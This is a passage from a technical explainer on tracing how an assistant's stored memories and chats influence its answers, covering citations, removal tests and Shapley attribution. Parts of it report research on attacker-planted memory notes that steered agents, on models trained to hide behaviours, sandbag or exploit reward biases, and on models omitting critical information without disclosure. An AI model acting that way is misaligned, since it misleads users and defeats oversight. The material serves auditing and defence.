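The paper's remedy is to randomize what goes into the context. Of the six slots, the ordinary search fills four, and the other two go to memories drawn from a pool of about 32. Over 90 runs of the same question, the 180 random slots give each memory in the pool five or six guaranteed appearances. The researchers allocated them evenly because independent random draws would have left about a third of the pool with fewer than five. The estimated effect of a memory is then a difference between two averages:

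*Û*<sub>R</sub>(*m*) = average score of runs with *m* in the context − average score of runs without it

One question asked which streaming service a user had started using most recently, and the correct answer was Disney+. A message mentioning a free trial of Disney+ ranked 23rd of 458, far below the cut-off. Randomly removing memories from the store produced the same context in all 90 runs, so the message's estimated effect was exactly zero. With random slots, the message appeared six times and raised the score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.704 (standard error 0.329). An estimate from six appearances is rough, but random slots did test the message's effect, which random removal did not.

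The researchers checked whether the method, overall, gave required memories higher estimated effects than other memories. They measured this with AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen required memory scores higher than a randomly chosen memory that isn't required. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Randomly removing memories from the store gave an AUC of 0.54, and random slots raised it to 0.66. For memories that the search retrieved at least 80% of the time, the two methods were practically equal, at 0.655 and 0.658. The improvement therefore came from memories that the search usually left out.

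With an AUC of 0.66, the method still ranks the wrong memory higher about one time in three. Part of the shortfall may come from using the annotations as the standard, because a memory marked as required can make the answer worse by itself. When the model was asked for a user's total hours of gaming, a message about ten hours on one game lowered the score by 0.256, because the model tended to give ten hours as the total. The method also worked much better when it estimated effects for one question at a time. On LoCoMo, this gave an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.58 when the researchers pooled a memory's effect across questions. This is encouraging for an auditor, who usually wants to explain one preference on one kind of request.

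Random slots can make answers worse while the test is running, because they displace notes that the search ranked highly. On 30 LongMemEval questions, the average score fell from 0.223 to 0.197, which could easily be chance. Scores fell on 10 questions, rose on 14 and stayed the same on 6. The average fell mainly because of two questions where the ordinary search had found the right evidence, so the users who lose most are probably those the assistant was serving well. In a personal assistant, a random note could also bring up something awkward in an unrelated conversation, which this score would not measure.

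An auditor who has a copy of the memory store can avoid these drawbacks by running the test offline. The paper's reported experiments took about 80,000 model calls and cost $193, so the test need not be expensive. But random slots can't measure the effect of a note that the search always selects, because every run includes it. If "Mara is vegetarian" always ranks second, the auditor has to remove it deliberately.

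Choosing the pool is harder. The researchers built theirs with the required memories already in it, and the practical selection rules they tried found almost none of those memories. Including everything isn't realistic either. In a store of 487 memories, the same number of runs left 64% without a single random appearance. Someone investigating Mara's restaurants could start from a suspicion and fill the pool with every note and chat that mentions food, diet or her sister. But if the real source is left out of the pool, its effect won't be measured.

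## Checking memory citations and the assistant's own explanation

Mara probably can't see the retrieval log, but her assistant may show her something similar. For example, a link to the note "Mara is vegetarian" might appear under a list of restaurants. This link is a *memory citation*, a pointer shown with an answer that names a note, chat or file as having contributed to it. Mara can also ask the assistant why it picked those restaurants. If she could rely on the citation or the explanation, either could save her a lot of testing.

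### Three ways to make a citation

The simplest way is for the software to display what it retrieved. This list comes from the log and, like the log, is good evidence of what the model read but not of what affected the answer. For Mara's team dinner, it would show all three retrieved notes, including the one about eating before eight.

Alternatively, the model can write citations as it answers, for instance by putting a note's number after a sentence. This can be more selective, but the model generates the number like any other text, so the number may not match whatever influenced the sentence.

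Software can catch some invented or irrelevant citations. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), a design for an agent's long-term memory, calls an answer "citation-locked" when each claim in it has at least one cited item that supports it. In *Memadapter* (2026), a method for reducing undue agreement caused by memories, the model writes a trace alongside its answer, linking each major part to a source. The software confirms that the sources exist and support the text, then discards the trace and shows the user only the answer. These checks can't establish that the model would have answered differently without the source.

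A separate program can also match the finished answer to possible sources. *LMLineage* (2026) links each sentence an agent writes to passages in its input, including its stored memories, within seconds and without rerunning the model. It could find a source that the model failed to cite. However, because it doesn't rerun the model, it can't test whether the answer would change if a memory were removed. It might link "a vegetarian place near the station" to Mara's note even if the model would have suggested the place anyway. It would have even more trouble with "prefers concise answers", because a note like that shortens the whole answer and may not correspond to any sentence in it.

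### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini display

ChatGPT gained "memory sources" in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), they let users "see what context was used" in a personalized answer. The sources can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected emails. Depending on the source, Mara may be able to open it, correct or delete a saved memory, delete a chat, or mark the source as relevant or not. The sources don't appear when she shares the conversation through a link, but she can take a screenshot if she wants someone else to examine them.

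OpenAI warns that memory sources "may not show every factor that shaped an answer". For example, ChatGPT may list some of the most relevant past chats and omit others that it searched and referenced. The March chat about recipes may therefore have contributed even if it isn't on Mara's list. OpenAI's post and help page don't explain how ChatGPT produces the list. VentureBeat, a technology news site, called the list "model-reported" when the feature launched, but neither OpenAI page confirms this.

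When Claude searches past chats, the search appears in the conversation as a tool call (a request from the model to other software), and Claude's citations link to the original chats. Anthropic's help page doesn't describe any such links for the topics that Claude saves. If Claude had saved "Mara is vegetarian" as a topic, Mara could read it in her settings, but the restaurant list might not link to it.

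Gemini lists "Previous chats" among an answer's sources if it referenced any, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. Google's older page on saved information describes a similar label, "Your saved info". Google warns on both pages that Gemini may display the label incorrectly, so neither its presence nor its absence is conclusive. For connected apps, Google says only that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" the information it used, and suggests asking Gemini if it doesn't.

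### When the list and the log disagree

A company that gives its staff an assistant may keep its own retrieval log. VentureBeat warned that memory sources could then become a "competing context log", and advised companies to decide in advance which record to believe. The record made by the software that assembled the context is better evidence of what the model read.

Some mismatches between the log and the displayed list are harmless. If the log has three notes and the list shows only "Mara is vegetarian", the list may be incomplete, as OpenAI warns.

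It is more puzzling if the list names the March chat but the log shows that the chat ranked fourth and never entered the context. The software may be displaying the chat as the origin of the note, which is useful to know but doesn't mean the model read it. The chat's content may also have entered the context by a route the log doesn't record, such as a rewritten summary. If neither is true, the citation is wrong. An engineer who has the saved context can search it for the chat's text, but Mara can't tell from her screen which explanation is right.

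### Correct citations and faithful ones

A citation is correct if the cited item supports the statement it accompanies. *Citation faithfulness* is a separate property: whether the cited item actually affected the answer, as opposed to merely agreeing with it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, drew this distinction because earlier work had used the terms inconsistently. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from retrieved text.)

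Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany, and it answers "Berlin" and cites a document that supports the answer. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then cited a document that matched, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalization*. The answer and the citation look the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell which one happened by checking that the document contains the answer.

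Under their definition, a citation of document *a* for a statement *s* is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- *a* is among the retrieved documents;
- *a* supports *s*;
- *a* has a causal effect on *s*.

An auditor can check retrieval in the log and support by reading the document, but the causal condition requires evidence about the counterfactual.

The condition about support suits factual questions better than learned preferences, for which the causal condition is the important one. "Mara is vegetarian" doesn't support any claim about a restaurant's food or prices, but it can determine which restaurants the assistant names. It can have this effect even though it is false.

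### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that adding irrelevant material to the context shouldn't change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same. They tested this by giving real questions that Wikipedia can answer to Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model answered each question from five passages and cited them. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited a source for, usually two to four tokens, added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again.

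The researchers counted the cases where the phrase reappeared in the new answer. In those cases, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when the researchers had picked it at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

The paper's claim that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful comes from the worst of three artificial conditions, tested on one model. The experiment also had no control to measure how often the model would have cited the same documents without the added phrase.

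Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026). They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and about 500 questions from each of four datasets. The model received five passages per question and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. The researchers copied four consecutive words from a sentence into a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited for it. They left the originally cited passage in the context.

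In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

Their measure subtracts the control from the result:

attributable rate = *P*(cites the passage | words added) − *P*(cites the passage | words not added)

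In the main version of the test, the control is zero by design because removing the four words restores the original context exactly. The model always picked its most probable next token, so it would repeat its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for that sentence. Another version shows why a control is necessary. In that version, the researchers added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in 100% of the answers without the added words and in 79% to 90% of the answers with them, so the high rate with the words isn't evidence that they caused the citations.

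In the main version, the citation moved for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of sentences on the three datasets based on Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan summarize this as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, although the lowest figure is closer to one in eleven. The rate was 2.9% on the fourth dataset, which used web text. Because the rates vary this much between datasets, they can't be applied to personal assistants.

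The meaning of a moved citation is also debatable. After the change, the cartoon summary did contain the words of the claim, so the model may have been following its instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading but didn't check by hand how often it applies. A citation that doesn't move isn't necessarily faithful either, because the model could have known about Heath Ledger from training and cited the right article anyway. The test detects citations that follow surface wording, and one in seven is probably best read as a sign that the problem is common in this model.

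### Training for correct answers didn't help

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and an automatic check rewards good results. Here the main reward was for a final answer that matched the reference answer. Agents trained this way might also learn to cite the passages where they found their answers.

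None of the three models improved detectably. Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from the original model by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points across the datasets, and all of these differences could have been due to chance. R-Search had a higher rate of moved citations on every dataset, but the increase was statistically significant only on the web text, at 3.0 points. The study had a good chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, so it could have missed a small improvement.

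The result is unsurprising, because an agent that answered correctly got the same reward even if it cited the wrong passage. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers turned off the agents' search and gave every model the same passages. But the agents might cite differently when they search for themselves.

### From documents to personal notes

These experiments used documents and factual questions. Two other studies from 2026 used notes about a user, but neither measured whether citations to the notes were faithful.

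Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six models about the 2026 US midterm elections, keeping the search results fixed while varying the memories about the user. When a memory recorded a preference for a publisher, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. Even if a user checked those citations and found that every article supported the answer, they would not know that a memory had helped select the articles. A list of web sources therefore can't substitute for a list of memory sources.

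*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) covers a case closer to Mara's short answers. Five models answered questions about 100 everyday decisions, with and without the stored line "Prefers short, simple answers". For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the line raised the share of answers that left out something critical from 16% to 64%. For the other four models, the share rose from 4–9% to 12–27%. Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of the answers with such a gap gave no sign that anything was missing. The stored line clearly affected the answers, but a citation can't mark this effect because the omitted information has no sentence to attach it to.

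Cahyono also tested an instruction telling the models not to leave out important information and to disclose any omitted details in one line. The setting was harder, with a memory that described the user as anxious and preferring brevity, and a request to keep things simple. The share of answers with an undisclosed gap fell to between 2% and 8%, but 58% of Gemini's answers still lacked something critical, down from 68%. An assistant can therefore get much better at disclosing omissions while the preference still affects its answers.

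Some citations to personal notes may be more trustworthy than citations to documents, because the model is less likely to have learned the same facts in training. Its training data may include who played the Joker, but almost certainly not what Mara eats. If an answer begins "Since you're vegetarian", the model most likely took this from some text about her. But the note and the recipe chat could both suggest it, and a citation might name one when the model had relied on the other.

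A citation to a personal note can be harder to check than one for a claim about the world, because the user may have no outside source for something said in their own kitchen. For this reason, *REMORA* (2026), a voice assistant that helps people recall events in their own lives, stores a pointer to the source with every record. Mara knows that she isn't vegetarian, but she may not remember how she worded her request in March, so a citation without a link to the original chat would be of little use to her.

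An auditor with a copy of the memory store could adapt the test with added words. If the assistant cites "Mara is vegetarian" for its restaurant suggestions, the auditor could add "vegetarian restaurants" to the end of "Mara cycles to work" and repeat the request. If the restaurants stay the same and the citation moves to the cycling note, the assistant's citations probably depend on the notes' wording. If the restaurants change too, the added words may have affected the suggestions, which makes the result hard to interpret.

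### Asking the assistant why

Mara may ask, "Why did you suggest that?" The assistant's reply is a different kind of evidence from a citation, because the model writes it later, in answer to a new question. The reply will usually give a plausible reason based on the conversation and any notes in the context, but a model could write the same explanation whether or not the note affected which restaurants it suggested.

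The question can also change what the model reads. "Why did you only suggest vegetarian restaurants?" contains the word "vegetarian", so it may match the note more closely than the original request did. The software might then retrieve the note for the first time, and the model could cite it as the reason for a list it had written without seeing the note. A neutral question reduces this risk. If there is a log, an engineer can compare what the software retrieved for the original request and for the later question.

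The explanation is still useful as a lead. The assistant might mention a chat that Mara had forgotten, and she could then test the effect of removing it. A denial is very weak evidence, especially for a preference for brevity, which can affect an answer without adding any words to it.

### Whether a model can describe what it learned in training

An assistant that keeps its preferences as text can at least read its notes when Mara asks about them. If a per-user adapter had made its answers brief, there would be no note to read, and the model would have to describe a tendency in its own weights, which models can sometimes do, but not reliably.

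Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to do it better. They started with one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tuned hundreds of copies, each to behave in a known way, such as adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single extra LoRA adapter, the introspection adapter, to make any of these copies describe its own behaviour when asked. If *M* is the original model, Δ<sub>*i*</sub> the adapter that gives copy *i* its behaviour, and *A* the introspection adapter, the training adjusts only *A* to minimize

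*L*(*A*) = − average of log *P*(correct description | question; *M* + Δ<sub>*i*</sub> + *A*)

A further round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. The finished adapter can be attached to a new copy whose behaviour the auditor doesn't know.

The main test used 56 models with hidden behaviours, all trained not to confess them. An automated investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. In a separate experiment on behaviours similar to those in training, the share of correct descriptions with the adapter rose with model size, from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size, which suggests that asking an ordinary model what it has learned is a poor way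 to find out.

Naming the cause of a behaviour is harder. One test model had learned to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to hide this. It admitted to 16 of its 52 known behaviours with the introspection adapter and 2 without it. It never mentioned the behaviours' shared aim of getting high scores.

Something similar happened with nine models trained to comply with harmful requests written in code. In seven of the nine, the method detected at least once that the model would comply, but the descriptions didn't mention the code. Shenoy and colleagues think this is because the names of the codes had appeared only in the users' messages during training, and the models had learned to produce only the assistant's side. If they are right, this is a problem for tracing, because an auditor would want the model to name Mara's own messages and ratings.

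The adapter also produces many false alarms. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from two models that did this, but also in 15.8% of responses from models with other faults, so one such report only about doubles the odds that the fault is real. When the researchers applied the adapter to the original model, many of the behaviours it reported came from the adapter's own training examples.

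Researchers deliberately gave these models the behaviours they were tested on, and preferences learned from one user's history might be fainter and harder to report. The researchers also asked what each model did, not which training examples had taught it to do so. Even an accurate report, such as "I give this user short answers", would tell Mara only what she had already measured by counting words.

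### How to check a citation

Mara or an auditor can check a memory citation in six steps:

1. **Save the evidence.** Copy the exact request, the answer, the displayed sources and the time before changing or deleting anything.
2. **Open the cited item.** Check that it exists, that it is about the right person, and that it could explain the answer. If Mara's citation leads to the March chat, she will find that the vegetarian is her sister.
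3. **Compare the citation with the log, if there is one.** Confirm that the item was in the context for that answer, in the same wording. If it wasn't, find out whether the software cited it as the origin of something else that was.
4. **Look for uncited sources.** Search the notes, custom instructions and old chats for anything else that could have had the same effect.
5. **Test the effect.** Repeat the request with and without the cited item, several times each. Gemini offers a rougher check in its "Try without personalization" option, which regenerates an answer. Google notes that when a user turns personalization off partway through a chat, Gemini can still use the earlier messages, so a new chat is safer.
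6. **Ask for an explanation last.** Word the question neutrally, and ask it in a temporary chat, pasting in the request and the answer.

If the cited item passes the first three steps and removing it changes nothing, the citation may be unfaithful, or another source may have taken the item's place.

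## Removing notes and rerunning the request

A *removal test* compares the assistant's answers to the same request with and without one or more notes. If the assistant starts suggesting steakhouses when only "Mara is vegetarian" is removed, that note was keeping them off the list. A log or a citation can't show that a note had this effect. However, the test can mislead when two notes have the same effect.

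A company can't always replace reruns with answers it has already logged. Behnam (2026) proves in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* that if the software retrieves the same number of notes every time, fitting a statistical model to those answers can't determine any note's value, even if some were written with the note in the context and some without. Suppose the software always retrieves three notes, and their effects add up. The log might fit a baseline of 10% vegetarian-only answers, with the vegetarian note adding 70 percentage points and the other notes adding nothing. It would fit equally well a baseline of 40%, with the vegetarian note adding 60 points and every other note subtracting 10. Both versions predict 80% with the vegetarian note in the context and 10% without it. Logging more answers won't help, because each of them will have three notes too.

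In both versions the vegetarian note is worth 70 points more than any other. An auditor who assumes that "Mara cycles to work" has no effect can therefore work out the other notes' values, but that assumption has to come from outside the log. If the software always retrieves two notes together, the log determines at most their combined effect. Behnam checked 55 configurations of 14 standard memory benchmarks and found no note whose value the log determined. Changing how the software retrieved notes, partly by varying how many it retrieved, raised the share of determined values from 0.1% to 79.7% on one collection of questions but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

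### Running the test

1. Copy the memory store, and record the model version, the settings and everything else in the context.
2. Choose what to remove, and decide whether to delete it or put something in its place.
3. Decide whether the software may retrieve another item to fill the gap.
4. Run each request with and without the item, alternating between the two versions.
5. Score the answers without knowing which version produced them, and compare the difference with the effect of removing an irrelevant note.

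Freezing the system is harder when the assistant uses tools. If Mara's assistant adds "vegetarian" to a web search because of the note, removing the note changes the query, and there may be no saved results for the new one. The engineer should therefore run both versions at about the same time. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of harmful notes in the memory of AI agents, starts both versions from the moment just before the agent acts. The two runs share the same history, tool state and random seed, and they continue to the end of the task, so the comparison includes the effects of any changed search. Instead of deleting the suspect note, the researchers have a language model remove only the harmful part, and they discard the pair of runs if the rewrite didn't work.

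The choice of requests affects what the test can find. *ConMem* pairs each note with three requests: one the note should help with, one it should make no difference to, and one that creates a risk of misuse, for example by asking about a different person. Mara's twenty requests are all about restaurants, so they can't show whether the note also affects other requests, such as when she asks for recipes for a friend.

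Small effects take many more runs to detect than large ones. By the usual formula, an auditor would need about 100 independent answers per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 75%. Fewer than ten would be enough for a fall from 90% to 10%. Removing every suspect item together is therefore a sensible first step. If the preference remains, it comes from somewhere else, and the auditor needn't test the items one by one.

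### Out of the context or out of the store

An engineer can keep the retrieved items fixed and take one out, or delete the item from the whole store and let the software search again. If *M* is the store and *R*(*q*, *M*) the set of items retrieved for request *q*, the model then reads one of these:

context removal: *R*(*q*, *M*) without *m*

store removal: *R*(*q*, *M* without *m*)

In the log entry for Mara's team dinner, the vegetarian note ranked second and the March chat fourth, and the context had room for three items. Suppose all twenty requests work like that one, and 16 of the answers are vegetarian-only. If the engineer takes the note out of the context and leaves its slot empty, the count falls to 2, so the note's measured effect is 14 answers. If the engineer deletes the note from the store instead, the search brings in the March chat and the count falls only to 15, for a measured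 effect of 1 answer.

Both results are correct. Context removal measures whether the note's text affected the answers Mara received, and store removal predicts what will happen if she deletes the note. If an auditor reports only "the effect of the note" without naming the test, the figure could be off by a factor of 14 for the reader's purpose. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a method for finding harmful notes, freezes the retrieved items first so that changes in retrieval don't get mixed up with the effect of the text. If the software never retrieves a note, neither test can measure what that note would do.

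Mara's settings only let her remove notes from the store. She could imitate leaving a note out of a single request by pasting her notes and the request into an unpersonalized chat, then repeating this without one of the notes. The result would be rough, because the model may treat pasted notes differently from those the memory system supplies, but her store would stay unchanged.

### Two sources with the same effect

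The engineer now builds the contexts by hand, with room for both the note and the chat, and runs the twenty requests with each combination. The counts are again invented. (When Mara tried the same four combinations herself, the note alone gave 17. A difference of one answer between runs is ordinary.)

| In the context | Vegetarian-only answers |
|---|---|
| Note and chat | 18 of 20 |
| Note only | 16 of 20 |
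| Chat only | 15 of 20 |
| Neither | 2 of 20 |

When both the note and the chat are present, removing only the note lowers the count by 3, and removing only the chat lowers it by 2. Removing both lowers it by 16, so adding the separate effects to get 5 answers would understate the effect of Mara's history. Yang and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where either of two notes is enough to cause the whole of some harm, removing just one has no effect.

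An engineer could instead add each item to an empty context, as *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* does to decide which memories to use. This gives an effect of 14 for the note and 13 for the chat. It finds both sources, but their effects add up to 27, more than the 20 answers in the test. It would also miss a pair of notes that have an effect only together.

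### Dividing the effect

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a group's joint result among its members. Imagine adding the items to an empty context one at a time and crediting each with the change it makes when it arrives. The credit depends on the order, so the rule averages over all possible orders. For *K* items, with *v* as the number of vegetarian-only answers, the share of item *i* is

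share(*i*) = (1/*K*!) Σ<sub>orders</sub> [ *v*(items before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(items before *i*) ]

Mara's two items can arrive in two orders:

| Order | Change from the note | Change from the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Note, then chat | 16 − 2 = 14 | 18 − 16 = 2 |
| Chat, then note | 18 − 15 = 3 | 15 − 2 = 13 |
| Average | 8.5 | 7.5 |

The shares add up to 16, the joint effect. The Shapley value is the only division that has this property and three others: interchangeable items get equal shares, an item that never changes anything gets zero, and if two outcomes are added together, each item's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two.

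Deleting the note while the chat stays in the context prevents 3 vegetarian-only answers, even though the note's share is 8.5. The share assigns credit by averaging over contexts that Mara's assistant may never have used, such as the one with neither item. If the answers are independent, each share has a standard error of about 1.6, so these counts don't establish that the note mattered more than the chat.

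Shapley shares can also look nearly the same in cases that need opposite remedies. In the earlier example of a note that did nothing until Mara typed "always take my diet into account", the counts might be 18 with both texts and 2 with either one or neither. Each text then has a share of 8. Removing either would end that preference, whereas Mara has to remove both the note and the chat to end this one. A further calculation, which Yang and colleagues use for pairs of notes, separates the two cases:

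interaction = *v*(both) − *v*(first only) − *v*(second only) + *v*(neither)

For the note and the chat, this is 18 − 16 − 15 + 2 = −11, and a negative number means their effects overlap. For the note and the instruction, it is 18 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 16, so each text's effect depends on the other being present. An auditor with only two suspected texts can report all four counts instead.

Duplicate notes reduce each note's share of the credit. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has an example in which three agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them doesn't change the score, and each has a Shapley share of about 4.7. If an assistant had saved "Mara is vegetarian" in ten slightly different notes, each note's share would be about a tenth of the total and might look too small to matter. Notes with the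 same content should therefore be tested as a group.

Computing exact shares requires scoring every combination of notes, which means 8 contexts for three notes and more than a million for twenty. Yang and colleagues instead estimate the shares by sampling random orders of the notes. If *v* lies between 0 and 1, the chance that any estimated share for *K* notes is off by ε or more after *L* orders is at most 2*K* exp(−*L*ε²/2). For twenty notes and an error of 0.1, about 1,340 orders are enough for 95% confidence. This bound doesn't cover the noise in scoring each context. They tested the method on ten memory pools from long dialogues, to which they had added harmful notes. It found 85.9% of those notes and restored 82.3% of the failed tasks, 25.5 percentage points more than single removals did.

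### Removing items at random

A long context might have a hundred sentences, any of which could have affected the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a way to test them all with a few dozen model calls. Each call uses the same request with a random half or so of the sentences removed. The model doesn't write a new answer. It reads the shortened context and computes *p*, the probability that it would have written the original answer, or one chosen sentence of it. The method then fits a simple formula to the results:

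log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) ≈ *b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*d*</sub>*v*<sub>*d*</sub>

Here *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if sentence *i* stayed in and 0 if it didn't, and the weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is that sentence's score. With 98 sentences and only 32 calls, many sets of weights would fit, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a fitting method that penalizes the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to zero. This is reasonable if only a few sentences matter, as the researchers found for typical answers. The number of calls needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter but only slowly with the length of the context.

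With 32 calls, ContextCite consistently matched or outperformed scores based on attention, gradients, text similarity and single removals. In a test with a malicious instruction hidden in the context, it ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

The formula assumes that effects add up on the log-odds scale, and redundant sources break that assumption. Fitted to Mara's four counts without the penalty, it predicts vegetarian-only answers 68% of the time with the note alone and 62% with the chat alone, but the actual figures are 80% and 75%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected this kind of error when many sources contain the same information. They suggest leaving a few of the random removals out of the fit and checking whether the formula predicts their results.

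Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of its neighbours. Suppose a summary of Mara's chats has the sentences "Mara's sister is visiting in March. She is vegetarian." Without the first sentence, the assistant would probably conclude that Mara is vegetarian, which is the mistake under investigation.

A test can also miss a note's influence when later parts of an answer depend on earlier parts. If the assistant begins "Since you're vegetarian" and then names three restaurants, a test of only the restaurant names keeps that opening in place. The names may then seem not to depend on any note, because "vegetarian" is still in the model's input. An auditor should therefore test the opening too. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces influence through long conversations with AI agents, applies attribution recursively to follow these chains of dependence.

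### Cheaper methods

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds up the plain approach of removing each item in turn. It reuses computation for unchanged parts of the context, removes items in groups before testing the items within them, and can use a smaller model in place of the large one.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that avoids removals for each new answer. As a language model writes, components called attention heads give each earlier token a weight that determines how much information they take from it. Averaging these weights works for some models and fails badly for others. AT2 instead learns how much to rely on each head by comparing the head's weights with the results of random removals on 2,000 training examples. It can then score a new answer from attention weights alone, about as accurately as methods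 that need at least 32 calls.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that the number of model calls needn't grow with the length of the context. Their algorithm partially suppresses many tokens at once in random patterns, then uses derivatives of the output to estimate the effect of removing each one alone. The proof assumes that the output responds smoothly to this suppression, and their experiments used only a small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

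| Method | Model calls for one answer and *n* items |
|---|---|
| Exact Shapley shares | 2<sup>*n*</sup> |
| Removing each item in turn | *n* + 1 |
| *AttriBoT* | Fewer than *n* with grouped removals, and each call is cheaper |
| ContextCite | 32 in its main tests, 64 in those of *Tokengeist* |
| AT2 | The time of less than half a call, after about 64,000 calls for training |
| Liaw and colleagues | Depends on the error allowed, roughly in proportion to 1/error |

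These methods differ in what they estimate. *AttriBoT* and Liaw and colleagues estimate the effects of single removals, so in Mara's case even a perfect estimate would be 3 for the note and 2 for the chat. The methods that use less computation all need access to the model's probabilities or internal signals, so Mara and most outside auditors can't use them. Someone with that access could use one to pick out likely causes in a long context, then generate new answers with those items removed separately and together.

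### Finding bad notes after something has gone wrong

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, use removal tests to investigate agents whose memory contains notes that an attacker planted. For each harmful answer *y* to a request *q*, they compute every retrieved note's influence:

influence(*m*) = *h*(*q*, *y*) − *h*(*q*, *y*<sub>−*m*</sub>)

The score *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and *y*<sub>−*m*</sub> is the answer after the system deletes note *m* from the store and searches again. When the log lists the retrieved notes, the researchers can also remove a note directly from the context. They add up each note's influence across all the harmful answers and permanently delete nothing until the end, so that an early deletion can't affect later scores.

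The method combines this influence score with a contradiction score, which measures how strongly a note contradicts others on similar subjects. The influence score has a weight of 0.6 and the contradiction score 0.4. The method then deletes the notes with the highest combined scores.

The tests covered two tasks. In one, the bad notes made a model give wrong answers to some multiple-choice questions. In the other, they made a shopping agent buy one company's product whenever a user asked for a toothbrush. The researchers compared the method with deleting the same number of notes at random, deleting those retrieved most often, and deleting those that most contradicted their neighbours. The table gives the attack's success rate before and after each kind of deletion:

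| Task and model | Before | Random | Most retrieved | Most contradictory | MemAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 74.0% | 67.0% | 58.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 77.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 87.3% | 69.2% | 78.3% | 0.0% |

(For DeepSeek, the paper also reports 0% in what appears to be the same setting.) Deleting the most frequently retrieved notes hardly helped, so retrieval counts were again a weak guide to which notes mattered.

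With GPT-4o, when only the influence score was used, the attack still succeeded 32.0% of the time on the questions and 48.3% in the shopping task. The combination worked far better, but only near the chosen weight. The attack still succeeded on 34% of the questions when the influence score had a weight of 0.4, and on 29% when it had a weight of 0.8. Someone auditing a different system would have to find a good weight again.

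The method fails abruptly when there are too many bad notes. In the question task, it eliminated the attack on GPT-4o when 20% of the stored notes were bad, but at 25% the attack still succeeded 60% of the time after the audit. In the shopping task, the method worked at 15%, but at 24% the attack succeeded 86.7% of the time. Tan and colleagues attribute this to bad notes supporting one another. Removing one has little effect when others can take its place, and bad notes that are consistent with one another no longer stand out as contradictions.

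The same problem could occur in Mara's store without an attacker. When the note is deleted, the March chat replaces it, so the note's influence score would probably be zero. The contradiction score would help only if the store also held something like "Mara's favourite restaurant is a steakhouse".

### Scoring notes while the assistant is working

Reruns are too slow to do before every answer, so Pan and colleagues run them in advance and train a model to predict the results. They repeat each pair of runs three times and take a majority vote on four outcomes: whether neutralizing the note changed the agent's next action, stopped an attack, stopped a rule violation, or rescued a failed task. The model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, takes the request, the history and the retrieved notes, and predicts these outcomes for each note. If the highest of the four predictions passes a threshold, another model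 rewrites the note before it reaches the agent.

This added 1.52 seconds per task, and doing the reruns directly took roughly 20 times as long. On one benchmark, the defence reduced the success rate of a simple attack from 46.68% to 5.28% and raised the share of tasks completed from 47.71% to 77.28%.

The prediction is weaker evidence about a particular note than a removal test. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the prediction model caught 55% to 73% of the harmful notes at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. On the hardest benchmark, only about 4% of notes were harmful, so about four in five flagged notes would have been harmless. That may be acceptable for a safeguard that only rewrites notes, but an auditor should confirm a flagged note with real reruns. The training data also came from changing one note at a time, which Pan and colleagues acknowledge misses interactions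 between notes. If two harmful notes are redundant, the model could learn to treat each as harmless.

### Notes that repeat what the model already knows

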